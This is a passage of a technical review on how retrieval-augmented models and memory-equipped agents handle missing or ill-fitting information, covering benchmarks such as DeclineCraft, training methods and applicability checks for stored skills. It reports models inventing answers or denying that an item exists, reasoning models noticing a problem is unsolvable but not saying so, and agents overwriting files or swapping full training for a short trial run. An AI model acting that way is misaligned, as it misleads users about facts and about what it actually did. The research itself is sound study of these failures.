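To write each question, a language model first turned old passages into a short scenario, such as a player riding a horse across the plains. It then took a fact from a passage on a related subject and wrote a question with that fact as its answer. The fact came from the old pages for answerable questions and from the new pages for unanswerable ones. A second model checked that the old pages answered the answerable questions but not the unanswerable ones, and the researchers reviewed all the unanswerable questions by hand. The final set has 700 answerable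 and 300 unanswerable questions.

To check whether the models already knew the new facts from training, the researchers asked them the unanswerable questions without retrieval. GPT-OSS 120B did best, with 19.8% correct, though its training data ended before any of the new pages existed. It must have guessed from older game rules, and such guessing could also explain the other models' scores.

One question was how many armor points a horse gets from copper horse armor. The answer is four, but the old pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond armor. Gemma 4 31B correctly abstained, replying that the context did not contain the answer and that it would need to know whether copper horse armor exists. Llama 3.3 70B, answering without retrieval, answered eight, which is a confabulation, an invented detail that fills a gap in knowledge.

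Qwen3 32B, with thinking enabled so that it writes out its reasoning before answering, replied that copper horse armor was not a recognised item and would therefore provide 0 points. It then gave the value for golden armor. Thakur and colleagues call this a premise denial, in which the model claims without support that the thing in the question does not exist. The old pages show only that nobody had documented the item by March 2025.

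A person who has just seen copper horse armor in the game would probably dismiss the denial, but an agent may act on it. For example, if a colleague asks an agent to use a command-line option that a library added last month, and the agent's stored documentation is older, it might conclude that the option is a typo and delete it.

### One search helps, further searches hurt

Thirteen of the models ran both with and without thinking, which made 40 configurations. Each answered every question under three conditions. In the third, the model judged whether its passages were sufficient and could request up to two more rounds of retrieval. The table gives averages over the 40 configurations.

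| | No retrieval | One retrieval | Further rounds allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable: correct abstention | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Unanswerable: premise denial | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| Unanswerable: unsupported answer | 50.5% | 29.8% | 36.1% |
| Answerable: accuracy | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

A single retrieval helped almost every model, probably because a list of four armor types without copper makes the gap visible. The models also attempted more of the answerable questions, 97.3% compared with 90.6% before. They still failed to acknowledge the gap in 44% of the unanswerable cases.

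Further retrieval significantly lowered correct abstention in 30 of the 40 configurations and raised it in none, while accuracy on answerable questions hardly changed. For example, GPT-OSS 120B correctly abstained after one retrieval when asked about the types of Sulfur Cube, a creature added after the cut-off. After further rounds, it had found the page on the Magma Cube, an older creature, and answered that the two were the same.

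More retrieved text seems to be part of the reason models fail to notice the gap. Across 11 models, correct abstention averaged 56.8% with five passages, 51.7% with ten and 44.9% with further rounds of retrieval. Each extra passage may contain a near match that the model mistakes for the answer. The further rounds also changed the queries and added a prompt about whether the context was sufficient, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of those changes from the effect of more text.

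When Thakur and colleagues removed the scenario from the query and asked only the question, correct abstention rose from 50.9% to 57.4%, with an increase in all ten models tested. An agent's query usually resembles the harder version with the scenario, because it includes a log, file names and a task description that all match familiar entries.

In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) found that even the first search can do harm. They gave nine models 1,188 web-style questions, half of them unanswerable, and allowed up to ten searches per question. Search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered correct abstention on the unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%.

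The difference from DeclineCraft probably lies in the questions. Xie and colleagues used questions with a fault that a reader can see without looking anything up, such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?" or a request for the capital of Georgia that doesn't specify the country or the US state. Searching can only distract from such a fault. In DeclineCraft the question is sound but the sources are inadequate, and the model has to look at them to discover this. An agent whose store lacks an entry is usually in the same position as the model in DeclineCraft. Both studies found that continued searching makes abstention worse. For OpenAI's o4-mini, answer accuracy levelled off after about seven searches, while abstention kept declining as the search limit rose to 19.

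Xie and colleagues also had a language model identify which retrieved documents indicated that a question had no answer and which appeared to support one. Six models abstained on 89% to 99% of the unanswerable questions when all the evidence indicated that there was no answer, but on only 16% to 20% when all of it appeared to support one. Only 13% to 22% of the documents the search returned indicated that there was no answer, because people mostly write down what they know. An agent's store is likely to have the same bias, since it mostly contains fixes that worked and rarely a note that no fix is known.

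### Larger, newer and more thoughtful models

In DeclineCraft, correct abstention was not significantly related to parameter count among the 20 open models (a rank correlation of −0.24) or to release date across all 27 models (−0.16). Accuracy on answerable questions did rise with parameter count among the open models (+0.60). This suggests that noticing a gap is not a by-product of general ability. With one retrieval, Gemma 4 31B, with thinking turned off, acknowledged 83.3% of the gaps while attempting 95.7% of the answerable questions, whereas Qwen3-Next, which has 80 billion parameters, acknowledged 13.0%.

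The result for release date depends on whether premise denials count as abstentions. If they do, newer models perform better, with a correlation of +0.47. Newer models in this sample therefore decline more often, but many do so by denying that the item exists. For a no-match flag, a denial is better than an invented number because it signals that something is wrong. But Thakur and colleagues are right to keep denials separate from abstentions, since some denials come with a substitute, as in the golden armor reply.

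Thinking has a similar effect. Without retrieval, enabling it lowered correct abstention by an average of 14 percentage points across the 13 models where it can be turned on or off. Abstentions became premise denials in 372 cases, and the reverse happened in only 51. When denials count as abstentions, the average change is +1.9 points, so the models declined about as often as before but gave a less honest reason. With one retrieval, the average effect was close to zero, because thinking raised correct abstention by 11.6 points in the six Qwen3 models and lowered it by the same amount in the other seven.

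*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including some with missing details, false premises or outdated answers. Increasing the size of Llama models from 8 to 405 billion parameters had almost no effect on how often they declined to answer. Two models with extra training in reasoning declined 24% less on average than the versions without it. They often invented the missing detail and gave a definite answer, even after expressing doubt in their written reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models notice internally that a problem is unsolvable but fail to say so.

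The models in AbstentionBench date from 2024 and early 2025, and DeclineCraft includes no Claude, GPT-6 or Gemini 4 model. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests the newest systems on a related ability, which is declining to answer when a model lacks a fact. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining. Claude Fable 5.2 leads at its highest setting, with 79% right and a net score of 67. It therefore answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of those it did not get right. For two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, that share was only 4%.

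The most knowledgeable model therefore isn't the one that admits ignorance most reliably. A model can also have a low rate without knowing much: LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest, at 8%. This test covers recall from memory, so it doesn't measure whether Claude or Gemini would notice that a retrieved entry doesn't fit. Frontier models may be better at noticing this than the models Thakur and colleagues tested, but a developer would have to measure that ability before relying on it.

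DeclineCraft covers only one game and one way of splitting pages into passages. Language models wrote the questions and graded the answers, though the grader matched the majority of three human annotators on 96% of a sample of 70. The prompt did not mention that the game might contain items newer than the model's knowledge. Mentioning this might reduce premise denials, but the researchers did not test it.

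Its questions are also easier in one respect than many that an agent faces, because a careful reader can find the mismatch by comparing the question with the old pages. The words "copper horse armor" appear in the question but not in the pages. A similar comparison would not reveal the problem with the stale migration, because its log matches the locked-database entry.

### Instructions to abstain

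The simplest remedy is to prompt the model to abstain when it can't answer a question. Xie and colleagues added a few examples of proper abstention to the prompts of six models, which raised correct abstention from 50.2% to 63.4% and lowered answer accuracy from 71.4% to 69.6%. The gain outweighs the loss, but the models still answered more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

A stricter instruction makes models decline more answerable questions. On a sample of DeclineCraft questions, Thakur and colleagues told models to answer only from the retrieved text and gave them a single passage. The models declined 93% to 99% of the unanswerable questions, but also 33% to 78% of the answerable ones. Many of those refusals followed the instruction correctly, because the passage was the right one for only 46% of the answerable questions. In an agent, such a rule would suit questions about facts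 that only the store can supply, such as a project's settings, better than general programming problems.

A prompt can also make a model much less likely to abstain. In *GRACE*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-chat on HotpotQA questions whose supporting passages were missing. The model recognised that evidence was missing for 76.0% of the questions with a plain prompt, but only 1.0% with SuRe, a method that builds summaries around candidate answers. The researchers attribute the drop to SuRe's assumption that the evidence is always sufficient.

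### Training to abstain

Training can make abstention much more common. Trust-Align trains a model to answer only from retrieved documents and to decline otherwise. In DeclineCraft, the 3-billion-parameter version acknowledged 89.3% of the gaps, up from 35.7% before the training. However, it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions, and its accuracy across all answerable questions fell from 49.1% to 22.7%. The loss came from refusals, since it was about as accurate as before on the questions it attempted. Other models averaged 65.7% accuracy on the answerable questions it refused.

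Part of this loss comes from a difference in rules, because DeclineCraft also accepts answers from the model's own knowledge. But Abstain-R1, which was trained to identify what information is missing, shows a similar pattern. Thakur and colleagues conclude that training moved these models along the trade-off between answering and abstaining but did not improve the trade-off itself.

GRACE tries to improve both sides at once by rewarding the judgement of sufficiency separately from the answer. Zhao and colleagues build training cases from real search results, adding the supporting passages in half the cases and removing them in the other half. The model must either quote its evidence or declare the evidence insufficient. In the second case it may still offer an answer with a warning. The reward is

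$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{invalid format} \\ 0.5 & \text{valid format, wrong judgement} \\ 1.5 & \text{correctly declared insufficient} \\ 1.5 + R_c & \text{correctly declared sufficient} \end{cases}$$

where $R_c$ measures how closely the quoted evidence and the answer match the reference. A correct answer earns nothing extra if the model reached it after misjudging the evidence.

The formula also implies a cut-off for answering. If the model gives probability $p$ to the evidence being sufficient, its average reward is $0.5 + p(1+R_c)$ for declaring the evidence sufficient and $0.5 + (1-p)$ for declaring it insufficient. The first is larger when $p > 1/(2+R_c)$. With an expected $R_c$ of 1, the model does best by answering whenever the evidence is more than one-third likely to be sufficient. A developer who considers false matches more harmful than missed opportunities would therefore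 need a larger reward for correct abstention.

On QASPER, a set of questions about research papers, training with GRACE raised Qwen3-4B's recognition of insufficient evidence from 42.2% to 74.9%, while its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 78.8% to 74.3%. The results on HotpotQA were less consistent. The Llama version's accuracy on answerable questions rose from 27.4% to 88.9%, but its recognition of insufficient evidence fell from 89.2% to 44.6%, so it missed more than half of the gaps.

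ERA, by Shin, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *ERA*, also takes account of what the model knows without retrieval. It trains on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one:

| Model knows the answer | Retrieved text contains it | Preferred response | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Correct answer | "I don't know" |
| Yes | No | Correct answer | Answers drawn from the misleading text, "I don't know" |
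| No | Yes | Correct answer | Wrong answers, "I don't know" |
| No | No | "I don't know" | Any answer, even a correct one |

The second row matters most for an agent with a false match, because the model should ignore the entry and solve the problem itself. In that case, Trust-Align trains the model to refuse, and GRACE trains it to say that the evidence is insufficient. In the last row, a lucky guess counts as an error because guessing would produce a wrong answer in the next case.

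ERA gives more weight to training cases where two small classifiers disagree. Both estimate whether the retrieved text supports an answer, but one sees only the question and the other also sees the passages. Each divides a total of 1 between "supported" ($S$), "unsupported" ($U$) and uncertainty. With $m_q$ for the first classifier and $m_r$ for the second, their conflict is

$$\kappa = m_q(S)\,m_r(U) + m_q(U)\,m_r(S)$$

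If the first classifier assigns 0.7 to "supported" and 0.1 to "unsupported", and the second assigns 0.1 and 0.8, then the conflict is $\kappa = 0.56 + 0.01 = 0.57$. Uncertainty in either classifier lowers the conflict, so a case counts for more only when both are confident.

With Llama 3.1 8B, ERA abstained on 75.9% of the unanswerable questions, against 59.6% for DTA, an earlier method that trains on the same four kinds of case. But only about half of ERA's abstentions were correct. With Qwen3-8B, ERA abstained on fewer unanswerable questions than DTA (40.8% against 47.6%) and gained mainly by answering more answerable questions correctly. ERA improved the overall balance with both models, but it would still be a weak no-match flag on its own.

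### Confidence in the answer

A developer can also leave the model as it is and measure how sure it seems of its answer. Shin and colleagues tested several such measures, including the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether its own answer is true. With Qwen3-8B and a cut-off of 0.5, the system declined 52.1% of the unanswerable questions and answered 20.9% of the answerable ones correctly. At 0.9, it declined 99.0% of the unanswerable questions but answered only 1.4% of the answerable ones correctly. These measures need a well-chosen cut-off as much as match scores do.

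Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023, measures disagreement between repeated answers. The system samples several answers to the same prompt, groups those that mean the same thing, and applies the entropy formula for match scores to the share of answers in each group. Grouping by meaning keeps differences in wording from counting as doubt. If four of a model's ten answers to the copper armor question are eight points, three are five points and three are seven points, the entropy is about 1.09. This is close to the maximum of 1.10 for three groups, so the system should abstain.

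Suppose the prompt contains the log of the stale migration and the entry on the locked database. All ten answers may recommend releasing the connection, each in different words. Because they mean the same thing, they form one group and the entropy is 0, although the advice is wrong. Semantic entropy can detect when a model guesses differently each time, but a false match tends to make the answers agree. Sampling again without the retrieved entry and comparing the two sets of answers would at least show how much the entry changed them.

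### Signals inside the model

Some researchers look in the model's internal activity for signs of a gap. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites that activity, a long list of numbers, as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. These features often correspond to something a person can name.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found features in language models that, at the last token of a name, respond almost exclusively to known entities, and others that respond to unknown ones. These features also influence behaviour. When the researchers strengthened a known-entity feature during a question about a made-up athlete, the model became more likely to invent an answer.

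One explanation is that the model abstains by default and that recognising a name suppresses this default. The model would then confabulate when it recognises a name but lacks the fact. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) restates this account, but its dictionary had features only for the language of refusal, such as hedges and apologies, and none that marked a confabulation. *HalluSAE* (2026) links particular features to particular errors, including swapped numbers and the replacement of one entity by another, which was the error in the Sulfur Cube answer. These results come from different models and methods, so it is too early to expect one feature to detect confabulation in general.

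Even a perfect familiarity signal would only show whether the model knows a name from training, not whether the store holds an entry that applies. All four combinations occur (the deployment tool is an invented example):

| | A stored entry applies | No stored entry applies |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar name** | SQLite reports a locked database, and the store has the fix | SQLite reports the same error because of a stale migration |
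| **Unfamiliar name** | A company's own deployment tool fails, and a colleague has left the exact remedy | The same tool fails in a way that nobody has recorded |

An agent that treated unfamiliar names as a sign of novelty would get two of the four cases right. It would wrongly flag the deployment tool with a known remedy, where the store is most valuable because the model has no other source. It would also miss the stale migration, because every name in that log is familiar.

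## What happens when agents follow experience that does not fit

An agent that relies on an unsuitable record of a past task may carry out a series of wrong actions, some of which it can't undo, whereas a question-answering system that relies on an unsuitable passage gives one wrong answer. The damage depends on how closely agents follow what they retrieve.

### Experience-following

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured this in three agents. One writes code to answer questions about hospital records, one plans a car's path for the next few seconds, and one identifies attacks in network traffic. Before each task, the agent retrieves one to four similar past tasks with their stored outputs and uses them as worked examples. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

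Xiong and colleagues found that when a task closely resembles a stored one, the agent's output tends to resemble the stored output. They call this experience-following. For every task, they measured how similar the new task was to the retrieved one, and how similar the new output was to the stored one. For the hospital questions, they compared tasks by the cosine similarity of their embeddings and compared outputs with a program that detects plagiarised code. As the agents stored more tasks and found closer matches, average input similarity and average output similarity rose together.

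The correlation alone doesn't prove copying, since similar tasks often have similar correct answers. A second experiment gives better evidence. When the researchers replaced the stored outputs with correct ones, the driving agent retrieved the same examples but performed better from the start. When they instead added random errors to its initial store, its performance dropped rapidly within 500 tasks.

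Xiong and colleagues name two problems that result. In error propagation, the agent repeats a mistake from a stored output and may then store the new mistake too. The driving agent succeeded in 40.5% of cases with a fixed store of 180 correct records, but in only 32.5% when it also stored everything it did. In misaligned experience replay, a record looks like a good match but repeatedly proves to be a poor example. The researchers therefore deleted any record that the agent had retrieved at least five times with poor average results. The deleted records were about as similar to new tasks as the other records were, but the agent's outputs were far less similar to the outputs in the deleted records. In a store that already admitted only correct runs, these deletions raised accuracy on the hospital questions from 38.9% to 42.7%.

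Agents follow a stored entry most closely when its input is very similar to the current one, as it is by definition in a hard negative. An agent that faces the stale migration and retrieves the locked-database entry is therefore likely to release the connection.

### Full records and short lessons

The form of an entry also affects how closely agents follow it. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered the retrieved entries in four memory systems and checked whether the results changed. Agents relied heavily on full records of past runs. On most tasks, success fell sharply when the researchers emptied these records or replaced them with records of unrelated tasks. Short lessons drawn from past runs had much less influence. In ReasoningBank, a system that stores only lessons, removing the lessons lowered success on web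 tasks, but replacing their text with meaningless symbols made almost no difference. Larger and newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, showed the same pattern.

A full record of a slightly different task can harm an agent's performance. In *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, Hu, Long and Wang (2026) tested this in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. An agent worked through 200 tasks of the form "put X in Y" and then 200 of the form "put a clean X in Y", keeping its records from both. It then succeeded on 71.0% of 100 new cleaning tasks, compared with 80.5% for an agent that had stored only cleaning tasks. In one case, the agent had to put a clean bowl in the fridge and retrieved a record of a bowl task that involved no cleaning. It reasoned that a bowl on a dining table was probably clean, skipped the washing and failed.

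The older records lowered success by 26.1 percentage points on the harder tasks, which the agent failed without any memory. On tasks it could already solve, success was 4.6 points higher.

When Hu and colleagues stored short lessons instead of full records, experience from the simpler tasks raised success from 65.5% to 72.0%. They conclude that lessons transfer more safely between tasks. But the agent with full records started at a much higher success rate and fell to 71.0%, so the two methods ended nearly level. Both did better than the agent without memory, which succeeded in 54% of cases.

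The worst outcome comes from following a procedure for the opposite goal. *STRATA* (2026) describes such a case in ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments in which a wrong action can end the task with a negative score. An agent without memory solved the tasks that involve finding a living thing. Hermes, which stores concrete procedures, retrieved one for a similar-looking but opposite goal, and the agent followed it exactly. The agent scored −100 with one model and −80 with another. STRATA links experiences with opposing goals, so that retrieving one also retrieves a warning and the experience for the correct goal. This raised the ScienceWorld score from 78.7 to 89.8 when people placed the links by hand, and to 96.7 when a rule placed them. The warning appeared in all three trap tasks, but success still depended on whether the model followed it.

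### Causes of 355 failures

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, examined failures across five memory methods and several kinds of task. They selected tasks that an agent had solved in all three runs without memory and then failed with it, which gave 355 failures. For each one, a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compared the failed run with a successful one, located the first step where they diverged and assigned a cause:

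| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The entry was wrong | 70 | A rule that a lamp task ends once the object lies beside the lit lamp, when the agent must in fact hold the object |
| The entry was sound but did not cover the task | 41 | Advice on replying to text messages, which led the agent to send a confirmation that nobody had requested |
| The agent misused a sound entry that did cover the task | 45 | A procedure for building a circuit, which the agent copied while dropping a step that the task required |
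| The agent overlooked a better entry | 28 | Advice to wait until a temperature levels off, when another entry gave the right moment to stop |
| No link to memory | 171 | – |

In 184 cases, or 52%, the agent had followed an entry that led to the failure. A model made these judgements from the agents' written reasoning, which, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, may not show what produced the outcome.

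A detector that recognised every wrong or out-of-scope entry could have prevented at most 111 of these failures, or 31%. When agents misused or overlooked an entry, the store contained suitable guidance, so a no-match flag would have been a false alarm.

The mix of causes depends on how a method writes its entries. Of the 70 failures from wrong entries, 31 came from ExpeL, which distils general rules from successful runs, and only two came from Agent Workflow Memory, which extracts step-by-step workflows. Agent Workflow Memory also had 11 failures from entries used outside their scope and 13 from misuse.

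Wrong entries arise because the record of a run shows only success or failure, so whatever writes the lesson has to guess which actions mattered and under what conditions. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports that repeated rewriting adds to the problem, because agents group experiences that don't share an underlying structure and then generalise from them. In one test, GPT-5.4 solved all 19 visual puzzles without memory, but its accuracy fell sharply as it kept revising its lessons.

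These wrong lessons had an effect even though agents often ignore lessons. Both findings can be true because an agent can act on a plausible rule about lamp tasks but not on meaningless symbols, and because it can ignore most of its lessons and still follow a few bad ones.

### Gain, Regression and the rerun baseline

An average success rate hides harm. A memory that rescues ten tasks and ruins five has the same average as one that rescues five and ruins none. Lee and colleagues therefore measure the two effects separately. They run the agent three times on each task $i$ without memory and take the majority outcome $B_i$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If $M_{i,t}$ is the outcome of run $t$ with memory, then

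$$\mathrm{Gain} = \Pr(M_{i,t}=1 \mid B_i=0), \qquad \mathrm{Regression} = \Pr(M_{i,t}=0 \mid B_i=1)$$

Gain is the agent's success rate with memory on tasks that it fails without memory, and Regression is its failure rate with memory on tasks that it solves without memory. In PlanCraft, a set of crafting tasks from Minecraft, the agent failed 75 tasks without memory and solved 125. When its memory was a plain list of lessons, it solved an average of 43.3 of the 75 and failed 6.7 of the 125, a Gain of 58% and a Regression of 5%.

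The memory may not have caused all of those 6.7 failures, because agents act differently from one run to the next. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of solving a task on each run. The agent then has a 97% chance of solving the task in at least two of three runs, which would set $B_i$ to 1, but it would still fail the next run 10% of the time. A set of such tasks would show a Regression of about 10% even without memory.

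The researchers measured this effect by running the agent without memory three more times and scoring those runs against the same $B_i$. These reruns had an average Regression of 9.7% across eight test suites. The existing memory methods had similar or higher rates, so much of their apparent harm could be due to chance. Chance would also explain many of the 171 failures with no link to memory.

A Regression below the baseline means that memory makes the agent more consistent on tasks it usually solves. Memory can still cause some failures, as long as it prevents more. Developers therefore need to compare the results with a rerun to see the net effect, and examine individual failures to find the bad memory entries.

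### Linking a lesson to its source

A run that produces a wrong lesson often contains evidence against that lesson. The lamp rule came partly from a run in which the agent lit a lamp next to a pencil, but the task ended only when the agent picked up the pencil.

Lee and colleagues built WikiTrace so that agents can check a lesson against the run it came from. It links each lesson to a summary of why that run succeeded or failed, and to the full record of the run. The agent receives all the lessons at the start. It is instructed to open the source when a lesson lacks a needed detail, comes from a failed run or conflicts with another lesson, and whenever an action fails.

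| | Average score | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 79.5 | 9.7% (rerun) |
| Lessons alone | 87.0 | 6.5% |
| The same lessons with links to their sources | 90.2 | 4.5% |

With the links, failures from wrong or out-of-scope lessons fell from 26 to 13, while the cost per task rose by 17%. The links helped most after something had gone wrong. When the agent opened a source after a blocked attempt or a doubt about a lesson, it scored 10.4 points higher than with the lessons alone, compared with 3.7 points when nothing had gone wrong. The agent chose when to look, so these runs may also differ in other ways.

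The source of the locked-database entry would probably show that a second connection was open at the time, and the agent could then check for one in the present case. But the agent has little reason to open the source, because the entry gives a clear fix, comes from a successful run and conflicts with nothing else in the store. Under WikiTrace's instructions, the agent would probably consult the source only after the entry's fix, releasing the connection, had failed. WikiTrace also places every lesson in the prompt, so a large store would need a search step, with the problems of similarity search.

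### When memory does worse than no memory

In *XferAgent*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) compared six memory methods with no memory on 301 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that require several steps of research with tools such as web search. The results with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna were:

| Method | Correct | Difference from no memory |
|---|---|---|
| XferAgent | 52.2% | +12 tasks |
| No memory | 48.2% | – |
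| ExpGraph | 47.5% | −2 tasks |
| AgentKB | 46.5% | −5 tasks |
| ReasoningBank | 46.2% | −6 tasks |
| Mem0 | 44.9% | −10 tasks |
| LightMem | 41.9% | −19 tasks |

All five competing methods did worse than no memory. However, the comparison has no rerun baseline, and another experiment in the same paper shows how much results can vary by chance. XferAgent's accuracy on 45 other tasks fell from 57.8% to between 46.7% and 51.1% when two of its settings were changed, even though the changes did not affect which experiences it received. A gap of two tasks in 301 is therefore no evidence of harm, but LightMem's gap of 19 is harder to attribute to chance.

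The ranking also varies with the model and the type of task. With Qwen3-Next-80B, AgentKB did slightly better than no memory on GAIA (28.9% against 27.6%). On ALFWorld, with a third model, AgentKB and ExpGraph both reached 88.3%, compared with 84.7% without memory.

XferAgent ranks experiences partly by how well agents did on earlier tasks with the same experience in their prompt. It supplies none if the best score is below a threshold. When the researchers removed past outcomes from the ranking, accuracy fell to 48.2%, the same as with no memory. This fits Xiong and colleagues' finding that past results can reveal poor examples that similarity scores do not. However, the difference was 12 tasks and may again be partly due to chance.

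### The value of a partial match

An agent could avoid these failures by rejecting every entry that doesn't fit exactly, but it would also lose useful help. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents only entries from other kinds of programming task. An agent fixing bugs in a large project, for example, might receive lessons from short programming puzzles. With GPT-5-mini and short general lessons, the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts rose from 52.3% to 56.0% across six benchmarks. The average success rate of single attempts rose by 1.9 percentage points.

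The agents benefited mostly from working habits, and specific algorithms accounted for only 5.5% of the benefit. In one case, an agent had learned from a puzzle to write a small test before submitting, and this lesson helped it fix a bug in Django, a large web framework, which it had failed to fix without memory. Full records from other domains helped less than lessons, with a gain of 1.1 points. On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, full records lowered the success rate from 31.5% to 27.0%.

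Kim and colleagues also examined tasks that the agent solved without memory but failed with it, and found three main patterns:

- **Domain-mismatched anchoring.** An entry that looks similar but has a different structure leads the agent to start from wrong assumptions.
- **False validation confidence.** The agent runs the superficial checks that an entry recommends and takes them as proof that its solution meets the requirements.
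- **Misapplied best practice.** The agent applies a routine that worked elsewhere even though it violates the requirements of the new task.

In one failure, the agent had to complete a C++ program that converts ages into years on other planets. It retrieved an unsuitable workflow, for writing a file in R, and used the same method to overwrite the existing C++ files without checking their structure. In another, the agent distorted sound advice. It retrieved a lesson about checking that all files are present before a long experiment, and cited it as a reason to do a short trial run instead of the full training that the task required.

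Stricter selection did not solve the problem. When Kim and colleagues had a language model choose the three most helpful entries from 20 candidates, the agent solved 59.8% of tasks on three of the benchmarks, compared with 63.0% with plain similarity search and 58.4% with no memory. They suggest this is likely because it is hard to predict at the start of a long task which knowledge the agent will need. When a model rewrote the entries to suit the task, the agent solved 60.8%, also less than with plain search.

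Rewriting stored records can work well when the mismatch is known and narrow. In *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents records of successful ALFWorld runs that used an outdated command format. With Qwen2.5-14B, success fell from 72.4% without memory to 20.1%. Cutting the records to about an eighth of their length raised it only to 23.1%, so length was not the main problem. When the researchers used a fixed table to translate the old commands into new ones, changing 19 of 877 lines, success rose to 82.1%.

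A filter that rejected those records as outdated would have brought the agent back to 72.4%, almost ten points below the result with the corrected commands. The advantage of repair over rejection is less certain than it appears from these figures. The full method, MATE, also condenses the records, and its lead over no memory was statistically significant only with a larger model, where success rose from 87.3% to 93.3%. Exact translation also requires knowing how the old and new commands correspond, which people rarely know when the cause of a fault is in doubt.

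An agent can also use only part of an entry. The locked-database entry might explain how to list the open connections, which is useful whatever the cause. If the agent lists them before applying the fix and finds no second connection, the fix probably doesn't apply.

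## Checking whether a stored procedure or tool applies

Before an agent runs a stored procedure, it needs to check whether the conditions under which the procedure works hold in the present case. This applicability test is needed in addition to a sufficiency test, because a procedure can contain every command the agent needs and still be the wrong one to run. For example, the locked-database entry passes a sufficiency test, but releasing a connection helps only if another connection holds the lock.

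Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills*, define a skill as a set of instructions, supporting resources such as scripts or templates, and conditions for when to use it. They describe a tool as a single operation, such as a web search, whose description covers what it does but not when to choose it.

Classical planning, a branch of AI that dates from the early 1970s, has an exact version of the test. It represents the present situation as a set of facts $s$ and the goal as a set of facts $g$. For each procedure $p$, it lists the facts that must hold beforehand, $\mathrm{pre}(p)$, the facts that become true, $\mathrm{add}(p)$, and the facts that stop being true, $\mathrm{del}(p)$. The procedure fits when

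$$\mathrm{pre}(p) \subseteq s \qquad \text{and} \qquad g \subseteq (s \setminus \mathrm{del}(p)) \cup \mathrm{add}(p)$$

A stored procedure applies only if the agent can run it and running it would achieve the goal. In the stale migration, releasing a connection fails the first condition because no second connection is open. When the task is to solidify tin, a procedure for melting it fails the second condition. The agent may have the container and stove the procedure requires, but melting the tin is the opposite of the goal.

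Similarity search does poorly on both tests. For example, "heat the tin until it melts" and "cool the tin until it solidifies" share a topic and most of their words but call for opposite actions. Agents also rarely have complete lists of facts and effects, so practical systems approximate both tests with simple rules, a model's judgement or feedback from past runs.

### Case-based reasoning

Case-based reasoning is an older field of AI in which a program solves a new problem by adapting the solution to an old one. Agnar Aamodt and Enric Plaza described it in 1994 as a cycle of four steps:

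1. **Retrieve** the most similar past case.
2. **Reuse** its solution, with changes where the two cases differ.
3. **Revise** the solution after testing it.
4. **Retain** whatever may help with later problems.

An agent with plain top-k retrieval retrieves an old solution and copies it without checking whether it applies. The agent should make that check before reusing the solution, then test the result to see whether the check was right.

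### Skill-V: rules first, then a model's judgement

Ma, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-V*, store each skill as a contract. It contains the skill's purpose, its steps, its applicability conditions and a list of things that should be observable in a run that follows it. At the start of a task, the system selects skills as follows:

1. Rank the skills by cosine similarity to the task, and keep 12 general and 10 task-specific candidates, twice as many as the agent can receive.
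2. Check the contracts with fixed rules, for example by searching the task description for a word or pattern. A contract without conditions counts as applicable to everything.
3. Have a language model label each candidate as applicable, not applicable or uncertain, with a confidence score.
4. Remove a candidate only if the label is "not applicable" with a confidence of at least 0.8.
5. Drop any candidate whose similarity is more than 0.15 below the best one left, then pass on at most six general and five task-specific skills.

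The stale migration might go through steps 3 to 5 like this (the numbers are invented):

| Candidate | Similarity | Label and confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release a locked connection | 0.82 | Uncertain, 0.60 | Kept |
| Free up disk space | 0.76 | Not applicable, 0.90 | Removed by the judge |
| Restore a damaged database | 0.70 | Not applicable, 0.60 | Kept, as the confidence is too low |
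| Speed up slow queries | 0.55 | Uncertain, 0.50 | Dropped, 0.27 below the best |

The log doesn't show whether a second connection is open, so the first candidate is correctly labelled "uncertain". The agent then receives the wrong fix, because it receives a skill unless the checks rule out every candidate. This rule avoids discarding useful skills but lets hard negatives through. How to weigh an uncertain match depends on the consequences of wrongly accepting or rejecting it.

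If the model's judgements are still missing or incomplete after two attempts, Skill-V reverts to plain top-k retrieval, and the agent works from the nearest skills again. An outage at the model's provider therefore turns the filter off. Developers who rely on the filter should at least log when this happens.

On ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, the agent succeeded in 71.9% of tasks with similarity search alone, 89.1% with the contract checks added and 95.3% with the judge as well. These percentages match 46, 57 and 61 successes in a validation batch of 64 tasks, so the judge's contribution may amount to only four tasks. The judge confidently rejected 29.6% of the candidates during training, but none of these figures measures how many rejections were correct. In a separate experiment, the trained agent succeeded in 78.6% of tasks without any skills, which suggests that unfiltered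 skills lowered its success rate overall.

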